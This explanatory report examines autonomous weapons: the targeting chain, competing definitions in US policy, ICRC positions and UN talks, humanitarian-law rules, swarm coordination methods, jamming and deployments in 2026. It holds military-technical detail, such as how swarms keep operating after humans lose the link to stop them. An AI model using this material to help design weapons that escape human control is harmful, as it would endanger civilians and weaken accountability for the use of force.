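# Autonomous weapons and human command: soldier-like AI units and centrally controlled systems

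## How military force is ordered and what an autonomous weapon changes

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. An engagement is one use of force against one target, such as one missile striking one radar. Armed forces have long had autonomous weapons. Crude examples include a mine that explodes when a vehicle passes over it and a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself. Newer sensors and software can recognize more kinds of target, and one operator can now activate many weapons at once. Governments have discussed rules for these weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, and in November 2026 the Turkish news outlet Anews reported that they had agreed to continue for another two years.

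The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon does, not on its shape, though the popular image is a robot soldier. A missile can qualify, while a humanoid machine under remote control does not. Military machines can also fit into an army in very different ways. One might go forward with a platoon and do a small job for the officer behind it, while a single headquarters far from the fighting might control hundreds of others. Knowing who does what between an order and a strike helps show whether that difference matters.

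### One attack, from order to strike

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a manual for planning and running air attacks, divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. People informally call this sequence the "kill chain".

Staff plan most air attacks days ahead, usually taking 72 to 96 hours to prepare an order that covers 24 hours of flying. The commander of the whole joint force approves the missions in the order, and the authority to engage then passes down to the crews. If an enemy rocket launcher appears unexpectedly, the staff have to go through the same steps quickly, sometimes within minutes. By then the commander has already set priorities, stated how much risk is acceptable and issued rules of engagement, the directives on when and how forces may fight.

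Intelligence staff use those priorities to decide where to point their sensors. In the find step, a camera picks up an object that might be a launcher. To fix the target, staff turn more sensors on it until they know what it is and where it is. They identify it at up to three levels: first whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of equipment it is, and then, if they can tell, what it is about to do. In the track step, they must keep the sensors on the launcher. If they lose it behind a hill, they must fix it again and perhaps find it again.

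Selection and approval both happen in the target step. Staff in the operations centre check the launcher against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the damage to anything nearby, match a weapon to the effect they want, and ask for permission. This can be the slowest part of the process because there are so many requirements. The Air Force wants the command post with the best information and a direct line to the weapon's operators to have the authority to engage, although some sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander. In the engage step, someone confirms again that the target is hostile and sends the order to an operator, who has to receive and understand it. Afterwards, sensors record the result, and staff assess whether to recommend a second strike.

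The steps can merge. If the crew of an armed drone spot the launcher themselves, they find and fix it almost simultaneously, and they may be able to strike without a long approval process. So the number of people who look at a target before a strike varies a good deal, even when people carry out every step.

### Which steps a machine can take over

Software already does much of the early work. It can sift sensor data faster than any staff, compare readings from several sensors, and follow a moving object. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report from June 2026, describes a revision of the US military's joint targeting doctrine that senior officers approved in April without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes humans initiating actions at present and, in the future, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A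 Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

That describes practice, but US policy does not guarantee it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The governing text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the looser requirement that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

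Recent weapons differ in how much of the chain from detection to strike they carry out without an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a legal analysis from July 2026, describes several. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, but each drone could correct its course after losing the radio signal, recognise targets with its camera and detonate on impact. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The Russian V2U, which appeared in February 2025, reportedly carries out every step from detection to strike without an operator.

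The claim about the V2U comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source. A similar dispute arose over the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which a 2021 UN report placed in the Libyan civil war. Some analysts concluded that it had attacked retreating fighters autonomously, but the manufacturer disputed this. Outsiders will often be unable to settle such cases, because the same drone can strike the same truck whether or not a person chose the target.

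Assessment produces a recommendation about whether to strike again, though it looks like the most harmless step to automate because it only involves comparing pictures. If a weapon judges its own first strike a failure and fires again, it has restarted the chain without any human involvement.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the US directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that such a weapon carries a target profile, a generalised description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and applies force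 when its sensor readings match that profile. None of this needs artificial intelligence, so the ICRC treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, whereas the US directive leaves them out of its scope.

With the rocket launcher, people found a particular vehicle and then approved an attack on it. With an autonomous weapon, the commander first approves attacks on anything that fits the profile within a given area and period, and the weapon finds specific targets later. According to a more recent ICRC position paper (2026), the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

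A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because its pilot, who may be a continent away, looks at a target and chooses it. Under the ICRC's definition, the drone does not become an autonomous weapon if it flies itself to the area or steers itself onto a target that a person has already designated.

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition too. Such a program, which the ICRC calls a decision support system, might list forty buildings and rank them, and a person then decides which to attack. The distinction is clear enough on paper. It depends on that person actually deciding, and somebody who has a few seconds for each building may be doing little more than passing the list along. (Between full remote control and full autonomy there are also several intermediate grades.)

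### Command and control

"Command" and "control" mean different things, though soldiers usually say them together. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes the distinction from Australian military doctrine. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and makes decisions and leads. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Put simply, command is the authority to set a military task and the responsibility for its outcome, while control is the means of directing, limiting and stopping its execution.

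In the launcher attack, ranking launchers as a priority was an act of command. The radio link, the camera feed and the order to break off belong to control. Activating an autonomous weapon reduces control, sometimes to nothing if the weapon has no communications link. It does not reduce command in the same way, since whoever sent the weapon set the task and still has to answer for it. Armies already do something similar under mission command, a doctrine that NATO and many Western armies profess, in which a commander states a purpose and some limits and leaves the method to subordinates. But those subordinates are people, who can notice that the situation has changed and think about what the commander would have wanted.

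### The three rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, restricts every attack, whatever the weapon. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, and they also bind states as customary law.

Distinction means an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or at soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians fleeing in trucks of the same shape could set it off. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature of a military submarine carries much less of that risk, because few civilian objects resemble one.

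Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if its expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Destroying a radar on the edge of a town, for example, may justify breaking some windows but not killing the people in the clinic next door. If the strike is one of several meant to disable a single air-defence network, the ICRC accepts that the attacker may weigh its military value in light of the whole attack. The expected civilian harm still depends on where the radar is and who is near it at the time of the strike, and the user of an autonomous weapon may know neither when switching it on.

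Precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take to spare civilians: checking the target, choosing a suitable weapon, giving a warning where circumstances allow, and calling off the attack if the facts change. If a bus pulls up beside the rocket launcher, the crew may have to break off. An autonomous weapon may act too fast for anyone to call off the attack. In the ICRC's view, the law may then require the attacker to use a different weapon, if an available one would let a person step in and reduce the harm.

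All of these rules require judgement, which the ICRC insists must be human. It treats each engagement by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins at activation, so in its view the user must be satisfied before activating the weapon that every strike it might make would be lawful. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what limits follow from existing law. Present practice is fairly cautious. Mines aside, militaries generally use autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator who watches and can intervene.

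### Two cases

Suppose a platoon of thirty soldiers is working through a village with a tracked robot that carries a machine gun and a few hundred rounds. The lieutenant orders the robot to hold one lane for twenty minutes and to fire on armed fighters who come down it. She can see the lane from her position, and she switches the gun off when the platoon moves on. The hardware for something like this exists. A photograph published by the trade outlet Breaking Defense shows a US Army robotic combat vehicle firing in a live exercise in 2021, though one can't tell from a photograph who or what chose the targets.

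The other case is a command post two hundred kilometres behind the front. A few officers have batteries of long-range missiles, several hundred drones and a program that merges the reports from every sensor in the region. They give one order, to destroy the enemy's air defences before morning. The program assigns a weapon to each radar and launcher as it appears, and sends more where the first miss. Parts of this system also exist. Anduril advertises teams of autonomous systems under the command of a single operator, and the Pentagon said in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents for its commanders, with human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

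This report calls the robot in the lane a soldier-like unit, meaning an armed machine with limited firepower that carries out a bounded task for a local human commander. It calls the officers' drones a centrally controlled system, in which one command point or one piece of software directs many weapons, or very destructive ones. These are working descriptions, not legal categories, and either arrangement may or may not involve autonomous weapons. If the lieutenant picked each target herself, her robot would be a remotely operated gun, and if the officers picked each radar, their drones would not be autonomous weapons in the sense used in the legal debate either.

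Lawyers and officials draw different distinctions, based on factors such as a weapon's targets and how predictable its effects are. The US directive exempts some autonomous weapons from its special senior review, including operator-supervised ones that defend uncrewed vehicles by firing only at equipment. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and those whose effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. The treaty would limit the remaining weapons' types of target, operating time, area of operation and number of engagements. Under that proposal, the lieutenant's small robot would be illegal because it shoots at people. The command post's hundreds of drones hunt radars and launchers, so the ban on targeting people would not cover them. They might still be banned as too unpredictable, since the ICRC names machine learning and certain swarm technologies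 as likely causes of unpredictable effects. If the officers could foresee well enough what the drones would do, the drones might be lawful within limits.

Some readers will agree with that result, while others will think it is backwards. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn raised a similar question in Breaking Defense when he asked how the risks of a robot dog with a gun compare with those of a "massive swarm-of-swarms". Does the difference between a soldier-like unit and a centrally controlled system matter, morally or legally? If so, is it because of the firepower, the distance between commander and weapon, the number of machines that obey one order, or something else that usually accompanies these?

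## What the levels of autonomy measure

People usually compare military robots by how autonomous they are. Soldiers and journalists tend to describe this by whether a human is in, on or out of "the loop". The Pentagon has its own categories, and between 2024 and 2026 a UN expert group worked out a description for use in a possible treaty. People often treat these vocabularies as interchangeable. That usually does little harm, but some ordinary weapons are classified differently depending on the vocabulary.

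### Autonomy belongs to functions

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) lists navigation, flight control, communications, self-diagnosis and damage assessment among the functions that modern weapons automate, and points out that not all of these raise legal or ethical concerns. A drone may take off, steer round a hill and fly home on its own, yet fire only when its operator approves, so "autonomous" would accurately describe only its flying. In 2014 the ICRC introduced the term "critical functions" for those that do raise concerns, chiefly selecting and attacking targets, and most later definitions start from these functions.

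The parts that perform these functions may also be far apart. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020) describes a process in which sensors produce data about the surroundings, a system analyses the data, and force follows at a particular time and place if certain conditions are met. These steps need not all happen inside one machine. The UN group's draft of June 2026 accordingly described a "combination" of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components". Sari takes this to mean that the weapon, the other equipment or both may perform the autonomous functions. A radar on a truck, a computer in a tent and a missile launcher in a field could therefore together make up one autonomous weapon system, although none of them would qualify alone.

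The same reasoning applies to the command post with its several hundred drones. A drone that only flies to a set of coordinates does not select a target. But if a program at headquarters chooses the coordinates and sends them to the drone without human involvement, the program and the drone together arguably form an autonomous weapon system. An inspector who examined only the drone would miss this.

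### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle from detecting a target to striking it. A human is in the loop if the weapon can't engage a target until a person approves. A human is on the loop if the weapon engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if nobody approves or supervises the engagement.

These phrases don't specify when the person acts or what exactly the person approves. Suppose an operator picks a truck on a screen and fires a missile at it. She is in the loop when she fires, but if she can't call the missile back, she then has no more power over it than someone who was never in the loop.

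Official usage is looser still. The revised US targeting doctrine that NDTV reported on describes "human in the loop" systems as those in which a human initiates actions. Read literally, that definition includes a drone that an officer launches to hunt by itself, even though nobody will approve the target. The Pentagon's assurance about "critical operational decisions" is similarly weak because it depends on which decisions count as critical.

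### The Pentagon's categories

In Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense sorts weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but is designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable.

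The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons as having a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons as having a human out of the loop. It says these categories depend mainly on the operator's role rather than the sophistication of the technology. A gun from 1980 can therefore count as autonomous, while a missile with far better image recognition does not if a person chose its target.

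The directive's categories correspond only roughly to the loop terms. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, so an operator may select ten tanks in one decision, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous even though nobody approved each engagement separately. The directive also classes an operator-supervised weapon as a fully autonomous weapon that the operator can stop, rather than as a grade between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous.

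The wording also classifies semi-autonomous weapons by their users' intentions but autonomous weapons by their capabilities. Anduril's Altius drone does not fit neatly into either category. Just Security reports that it can execute a whole mission by itself, but the operator's final say on each attack keeps it semi-autonomous. A military could move such a drone into another category by changing the procedure and perhaps a software setting, with no visible change to the drone.

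### The UN group's description

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as mines and booby-traps. For most of its three-year mandate, the group worked from a draft that delegates called the rolling text. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising it. Box I of the June 2026 version describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one able to "identify, select, and engage a target" when no human operator intervenes.

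According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair later told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and that the agreed elements included a characterisation of these weapons. He had called it a working characterisation, and states may still revise it as their talks continue.

Descriptions of autonomous weapons have differed on whether identifying a target is separate from selecting it. In 2015 the ICRC treated identification as part of selection. The expert group listed it separately in 2019, and by November 2024 its draft described a system that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. The chair dropped "identify" in May 2025 because he thought "select" already included it. Some states objected that identification and selection are distinct phases of targeting, and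 that the shorter wording could blur the line between autonomous weapons and others. The word returned in December 2025.

The wording matters because each verb joined by "and" is another test a weapon must pass before the rules apply to it. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, recounts how delegations discovered in September 2025 that they disagreed about what "identify" meant. Some thought a weapon identified a target when it recognised an object that matched a stored profile. Others thought it had to develop the profile itself. The ICRC warned that this stricter reading could limit the description to weapons able to set their own target profiles. People normally write the profiles in advance, so a treaty with that meaning would cover very few weapons.

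The ICRC proposed defining "identify" as scanning the environment and matching what the system finds against a predetermined profile. The chair left this definition out of the next draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) instead included a subparagraph stating that a system still counts if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that a few observers thought in January that the subparagraph did not resolve the problem.

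Sari found at least five senses of "identify" in the group's debates, from a sensor detecting that something is there to a legal judgement that it is a military objective. Sari concludes that the choice of verbs matters less than how the operator and the system divide the work. This seems right, because even with a weapon that everyone would call autonomous, people do some of the identifying and selecting by deciding what it should look for.

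### Five hard cases

The table gives the most natural classification of five cases. Several of the entries depend on assumptions.

| Case | Loop | US directive | UN description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval close-defence gun firing automatically | On, if someone is watching | Operator-supervised autonomous | Included, though states have disagreed |
| Loitering munition searching an area for radars | Out, unless someone can call it off | Autonomous | Included |
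| Drone that locks on to its operator's target before jamming cuts the link | In when the operator chooses, out afterwards | Semi-autonomous | Excluded, if it keeps to that target |
| Landmine | Out | Outside the directive's scope | Outside, on the prevailing view |
| Target list that a person approves in bulk | In | Not a weapon system | Not a weapon system |

The best-known close-defence gun is the American Phalanx, which entered service in 1980 and has been adopted by more than twenty other states. It searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input during the engagement. A sailor who watches the console and can stop the gun is on the loop, but is out of the loop after walking away. Under the directive, the gun counts as operator-supervised in both cases because its design allows supervision, whether or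 not anyone is supervising.

The Phalanx appears to meet the UN description too, since it can do all three things without human intervention. Its defensive purpose does not exclude it. In a United Nations transcript from the evening before the report's adoption, the chair records the group's understanding that the description depends on a system's capability, not its primary function or the purpose of its design. Britain, however, had argued in 2018 that Phalanx could detect a target using parameters its controller had specified, but could not both detect and select one on its own reasoning. If "select" requires reasoning of that kind, most weapons now in service do not meet the description.

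A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area looking for a target to crash into. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further confirmation. Its operator chooses the area and the types of radar, but not the particular radar. Under the directive, a general class or type of target is not a "specific target group", so the Harpy is autonomous. It also fits the UN text's description, which still covers a weapon when its category of target is chosen in advance.

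An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions, as the Harpy does, but its classification depends on how much the crew decide before launch. If they fire it at one radar they have already located, it is semi-autonomous and falls outside the UN description. Sari notes that it begins to fall into the Harpy's category if the crew widen the release settings so that it can attack any radar of a given class within a search area.

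The operator of the drone that loses its link has already picked the target. Under the directive, a weapon that homes in on a target selected by its operator can still count as semi-autonomous. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked roughly like this. An operator piloted the munition until the final dive, and software could continue the pursuit if the connection failed. It is less clear that the drone is semi-autonomous if it loses sight of the truck behind smoke and then finds a similar one. The directive requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended to end the engagement or get more input from an operator. If an enemy is jamming the link, the weapon can only end the engagement.

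The UN text is harder to apply here because its main clause depends on what a system can do, while its exclusion depends on what people decided in a particular attack. A drone that can choose its own targets but is pursuing one its operator chose seems to meet both.

Nobody approves a landmine's individual detonations or can halt them, so in the plain sense of the phrase, the human is out of the loop. A pressure mine even fits the process Moyes describes, with the plate as the sensor, the trigger weight as a very crude analysis, and the explosion as the force. The U.S. Department of Defense excludes mines from the directive, and the UN group has regarded them as adequately covered by another part of the same convention. Sari also offers a reason of principle, that a mine typically reacts without choosing between alternatives. That's a fair description of most mines, but one that explodes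 under a truck and not under a footstep does discriminate a little. The exclusion probably has more to do with existing rules than with a clear technical difference.

The target list might come from a program such as Israel's Habsora system, which reportedly cross-references phone, image and location data, for example to check that a flagged phone number is at a certain address, and suggests targets to analysts. Suppose an officer approves two hundred of its suggestions together. The human is formally in the loop. The directive does not cover the program because it isn't a weapon, and a missile that flies to one of the addresses does not select its target. By these standards, the process includes no autonomous weapon, however briefly the officer looked at the list. If someone removed the approval step and connected the program directly to the launchers, the whole system would arguably be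 an autonomous weapon.

### When a group of targets scatters

In June 2026, the UN group addressed whether an operator who sets a target's parameters thereby intervenes in its selection. A system can still fit the group's description when a human determines a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. This leaves the boundary unclear, because a group can be described more or less specifically.

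At the final session, the chair proposed changing "group of targets" to "specific group of targets". *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), a transcript of the debate, shows that Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred the ICRC's alternative, "group of specific targets". Bangladesh reasoned that a specific group might still let the system pick individuals within a broad category, while a group of specific targets would mean that a human had determined each one. Spain thought the extra word added nothing. The chair eventually recorded an understanding, close to the Pentagon's, that the phrase means a grouping the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation, and not a class within which the system finds its own targets.

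Neither word order would affect the officer with two hundred addresses. That list is a group of specific targets in the most literal sense.

Ireland raised a different problem, as Brazil had. The longer a system operates and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. In an example from Just Security's July 2026 analysis, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones may then search for individual tanks. Doing so would arguably break the link to the original human judgement, and it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack would answer for an unlawful strike.

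On one reading of the example, if the drones can't tell those tanks from others of the same model, the target has in effect widened from one formation to any tank of that model, and a semi-autonomous weapon has become an autonomous one in mid-flight.

The Just Security analysis proposes that the Pentagon update its definitions without replacing them. It recommends clarifying how tightly bounded a specific target group must be. It also recommends that the directive cover what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and advise commanders at every level. Clarifying target groups looks manageable, since officials could set limits on time, area and searching again for a lost target. Agentic warfare is harder to fit in because the directive grades weapon systems, and in a network of connected machines most of the autonomy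 may lie in software that is not part of any single weapon.

### What a level leaves out

The lieutenant's robot in the village fires on a class of targets, armed fighters, while she watches and can stop it. She is therefore on the loop, and her robot is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon that fits the UN description. The distant command post's program also attacks a class of targets, radars and launchers. If the officers there can follow the attacks on their screens and call them off, the same three classifications apply, although the two arrangements seemed very different.

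This happens because none of the schemes accounts for the size of a warhead or the number of weapons that one order releases. A cruise missile flying to preset coordinates selects no targets, whatever warhead it carries. A small robot with a machine gun can have the highest level, but a very large unguided bomb has no level because the directive does not apply to unguided munitions.

The levels also give little information about command. The directive defines an operator only as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". That person may be the commander who set the task or a junior soldier following instructions, and may be responsible for one machine or hundreds. Two militaries could use identical drones at the same level of autonomy, with one giving a few to each platoon and the other putting them all under a single general.

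Finally, a weapon counts as supervised if somebody can stop it, whether or not that person would notice a mistake in time. An officer who has a working abort button and three hundred drones on the screen counts as a supervisor, just as the lieutenant with one robot in view does.

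## What separates a soldier-like unit from a centrally controlled system

The lieutenant's robot and the command post's drones can have the same level of autonomy, so something else must distinguish them. Four features matter: who or what makes the decisions and where, how much harm one order can do, how much freedom the machine has to interpret the order, and how many machines run the same software. These features often occur together, but they don't have to.

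### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose the lieutenant's robot keeps the same gun and the same order, but its camera feed and fire button move to a distant headquarters, where one officer authorises the shots of every such robot in the army. Hepworth and colleagues describe this kind of difference in terms of decision rights. A centralised force gives these rights to one person or a few, a decentralised force spreads them out, and most real forces do some of both.

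Distance alone probably matters less. According to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun held an intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025, with its operator about 10 kilometres away. The operator was much further from the robot than the lieutenant is from her lane, but still controlled only one gun at one intersection.

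If the robot is back under the lieutenant but a rocket that can bring down a house replaces its machine gun, the decision to fire is as local as before, but a mistake kills a family instead of one person. A single order that releases several hundred small drones can increase the harm in the same way as a bigger warhead.

A commander could also tell the robot to "keep the enemy out of the village" instead of holding one lane for twenty minutes. The robot would then have to work out which lanes matter, when to move and who the enemy is. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill". They said robots could search an area for "red things" if someone had first programmed what a red thing was. Language models have since made it easier to turn a loose instruction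 into a series of actions, though the machine may still not do what the commander intended.

A commander can also limit latitude by area and time. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. No such plans existed because the drones chose their own paths in flight, so the planners had to assign the swarm a box of airspace instead.

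Finally, a force can have widely dispersed commanders and still depend on a single piece of code. Ten thousand copies of the same robot, with the same gun and the same order, could each obey their own lieutenant, with no headquarters directing them. But if a software update makes them mistake a crutch for a rifle, they will all start making that mistake at about the same time, which engineers call correlated failure.

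### Four ways to coordinate many machines

The first feature needs more detail when there are many machines, because somebody or something has to divide up the work. Scharre (2014), in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II*, argued that cooperating robots would bring more mass, coordination and speed to the battlefield. His follow-up article, *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), orders four methods of coordination from most to least centralised. For each method, suppose that forty drones are hunting radars in a valley.

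Under **central control**, every drone reports what it sees to one planner, which gives each drone its task. The planner may be a program at headquarters or, in the designs that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, one of the robots. A person can intervene at the planner by removing a radar from the plan or halting the whole attack. The method is fairly predictable, but it needs a lot of bandwidth and has a single point of failure. If jamming cuts the planner off from the drones, they receive no new tasks. If the enemy destroys the planner, another robot with the necessary equipment can take over, such as the one with the lowest tail number. If the planner flies with the swarm, jamming may cut only its link to headquarters. The planner can then keep assigning targets after humans have lost the ability to intervene.

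**Hierarchical control** divides the forty drones into squads, each with a lead drone that takes orders from a higher controller. A person can direct the whole force from the top or a single squad. Scharre suggests that several people might split the work, with one monitoring the vehicles, another setting goals and a third approving the use of force. If jamming isolates one squad, it can continue under its own leader while the others still receive orders. Passing each order down through the layers causes delay, which gets worse as the group grows.

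With **coordination by consensus**, the drones divide the work among themselves by voting or by auction. Suppose the first drone is four minutes from radar A and nine from radar B, while the second is five minutes from A and six from B. Each bids its flight time, so the first drone wins radar A with a bid of four and the second takes radar B. People set the auction rules and the permitted targets beforehand, and they can veto the result if they still have a link. The drones need only a little bandwidth to coordinate this way, but jamming can still stop them. An article on countering swarms in War on the Rocks, an American security publication, notes that jamming can make a swarm "collapse" into uncoordinated individuals. Two drones might then attack the same radar, or each might fall back on whatever rule it has for working alone.

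In **emergent coordination**, each drone reacts to its neighbours and surroundings without negotiating, as starlings do in a flock. Its rules might be to keep fifty metres from the nearest drone, fly towards radar emissions and turn away if another drone is already diving. People exert most of their control before launch, when they write these rules. During the flight they might broadcast a new goal to the whole swarm or, as Scharre proposes, mark places on a digital map as attractive or repellent. Jamming communications doesn't disrupt coordination between drones that coordinate by watching one another, but it can still prevent people from calling back the attack. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli add that engineers may know exactly how each robot works and still find the group's behaviour extremely hard to predict.

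In their comparison, no method is best at everything. Methods that survive damage and jamming tend to be harder to predict and to influence once the swarm is under way. Designers can also mix methods. For example, drones can avoid collisions by emergent rules while a central planner allocates areas and a person approves each strike. So you can't infer from a swarm's coordination method whether a person approves its targets.

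Central control can mean that one controller coordinates the units or that one person commands them all. A swarm with emergent coordination can be mistaken for a group of soldier-like units because it has no central controller, but one commander can still launch all forty drones, or four hundred, with one order, and they all follow the same rules. Such a swarm is arguably less like the lieutenant's robot than a centrally planned swarm is, because it can do as much harm and there is no single place from which to stop it.

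### Why jamming moves decisions into the machine

A jammer drowns out a radio signal with a stronger one on the same frequency. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that most ground robots still need a constant link to an operator, and that they can avoid depending on radio by using either a fibre-optic cable or autonomy. The cable can't be jammed, but it limits how far the robot can go, and shrapnel or rough ground can sever it.

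An army that controls machines over a wireless link must decide what they will do when the link fails. They can stop, return to base, finish the last order or look for new targets. Stopping or returning is safest for civilians, but it lets anyone with a good enough jammer disable the force. Armies are therefore under steady pressure to let the machines finish their task, especially weapons that can't return, such as drones that explode on their targets.

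Armies usually give machines control of movement first. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) describes a robot that drove nearly 20 kilometres without operator input, along a route that soldiers had laser-scanned beforehand. The soldiers valued this partly because the robot could keep going when communications failed. The account does not describe the robot choosing a target. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) discusses a state television video featuring engineers from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence firm. The engineers make a larger claim, that one person can control 96 drones and that the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal".

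Jamming doesn't make autonomous firing inevitable, because a robot that loses its operator can hold its fire. An army may accept that from a gun guarding a crossroads, since the link may come back. Ground robots are also harder to jam than aerial drones, according to *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026). The risk is larger in mass attacks, where losing the link shifts decisions to the machines and gives them more latitude, while the number of warheads already in the air stays the same.

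### The state of the systems in 2026

Ukraine has by far the most experience with armed ground robots, though most of its ground robots carry supplies. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 missions in October, more than four times January's figure, the vast majority of them simple logistics runs. Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026) describes how the armed robots work. An operator sets a sector, and the turret patrols it, detects movement or heat, tracks whatever it finds and alerts the operator, who decides whether to fire. One operator can cover three or four sectors this way. The robots still need people nearby, because nobody can clear a jammed round remotely. The robot that held the intersection for 45 days reportedly went for maintenance and reloading every 48 hours.

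One of the weapons in that account is harder to classify. A company commander told Ukrainska Pravda that soldiers can give a grenade-launcher turret the boundaries of a wood, and that if soldiers on foot pass through the wood, the turret will "independently engage targets" by firing across it in a zigzag. This description leaves unclear whether a soldier or the turret starts the firing. If a soldier sees the infantry and starts the pattern, this is ordinary area fire with motorized aiming, but if the turret starts firing because its own sensors detect movement, it is an autonomous weapon aimed at people.

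Ukraine may also have begun to use such robots in larger groups. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) relays a Russian account of an attack by 28 robots near Lyman in late October. According to that account, eighteen robots carried two anti-tank launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosive charges. The Russian side claims to have repelled the attack. As of early November the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack, and Defence24 treats both the number of robots and the outcome as unverified.

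Humanoid robots get more attention than their record justifies. Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup that makes a robot called Phantom, is the best-known firm offering them for combat. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* reports that the firm sent two Phantoms to Ukraine in February 2026, where they did support tasks, and that no humanoid has fired a weapon in a conflict. The firm's $24 million from the Pentagon is research funding, not a production order. The firm planned to build 10,000 robots in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* reports that it had deployed about ten by September and that its chief executive called the earlier goals "pretty ambitious".

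A second model, announced in November, can carry 91 kilograms. RBC-Ukraine's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that Foundation's military work now focuses on logistics, that the firm doesn't rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them, and that it was late paying its staff in October. The US Army also held a competition for humanoid robots, which ended in September, and picked five winners from 103 entries. *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) quotes a researcher at one of the winning companies who thought each individual requirement was beyond current technology. His example was a robot that runs at 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load and operates for 24 hours.

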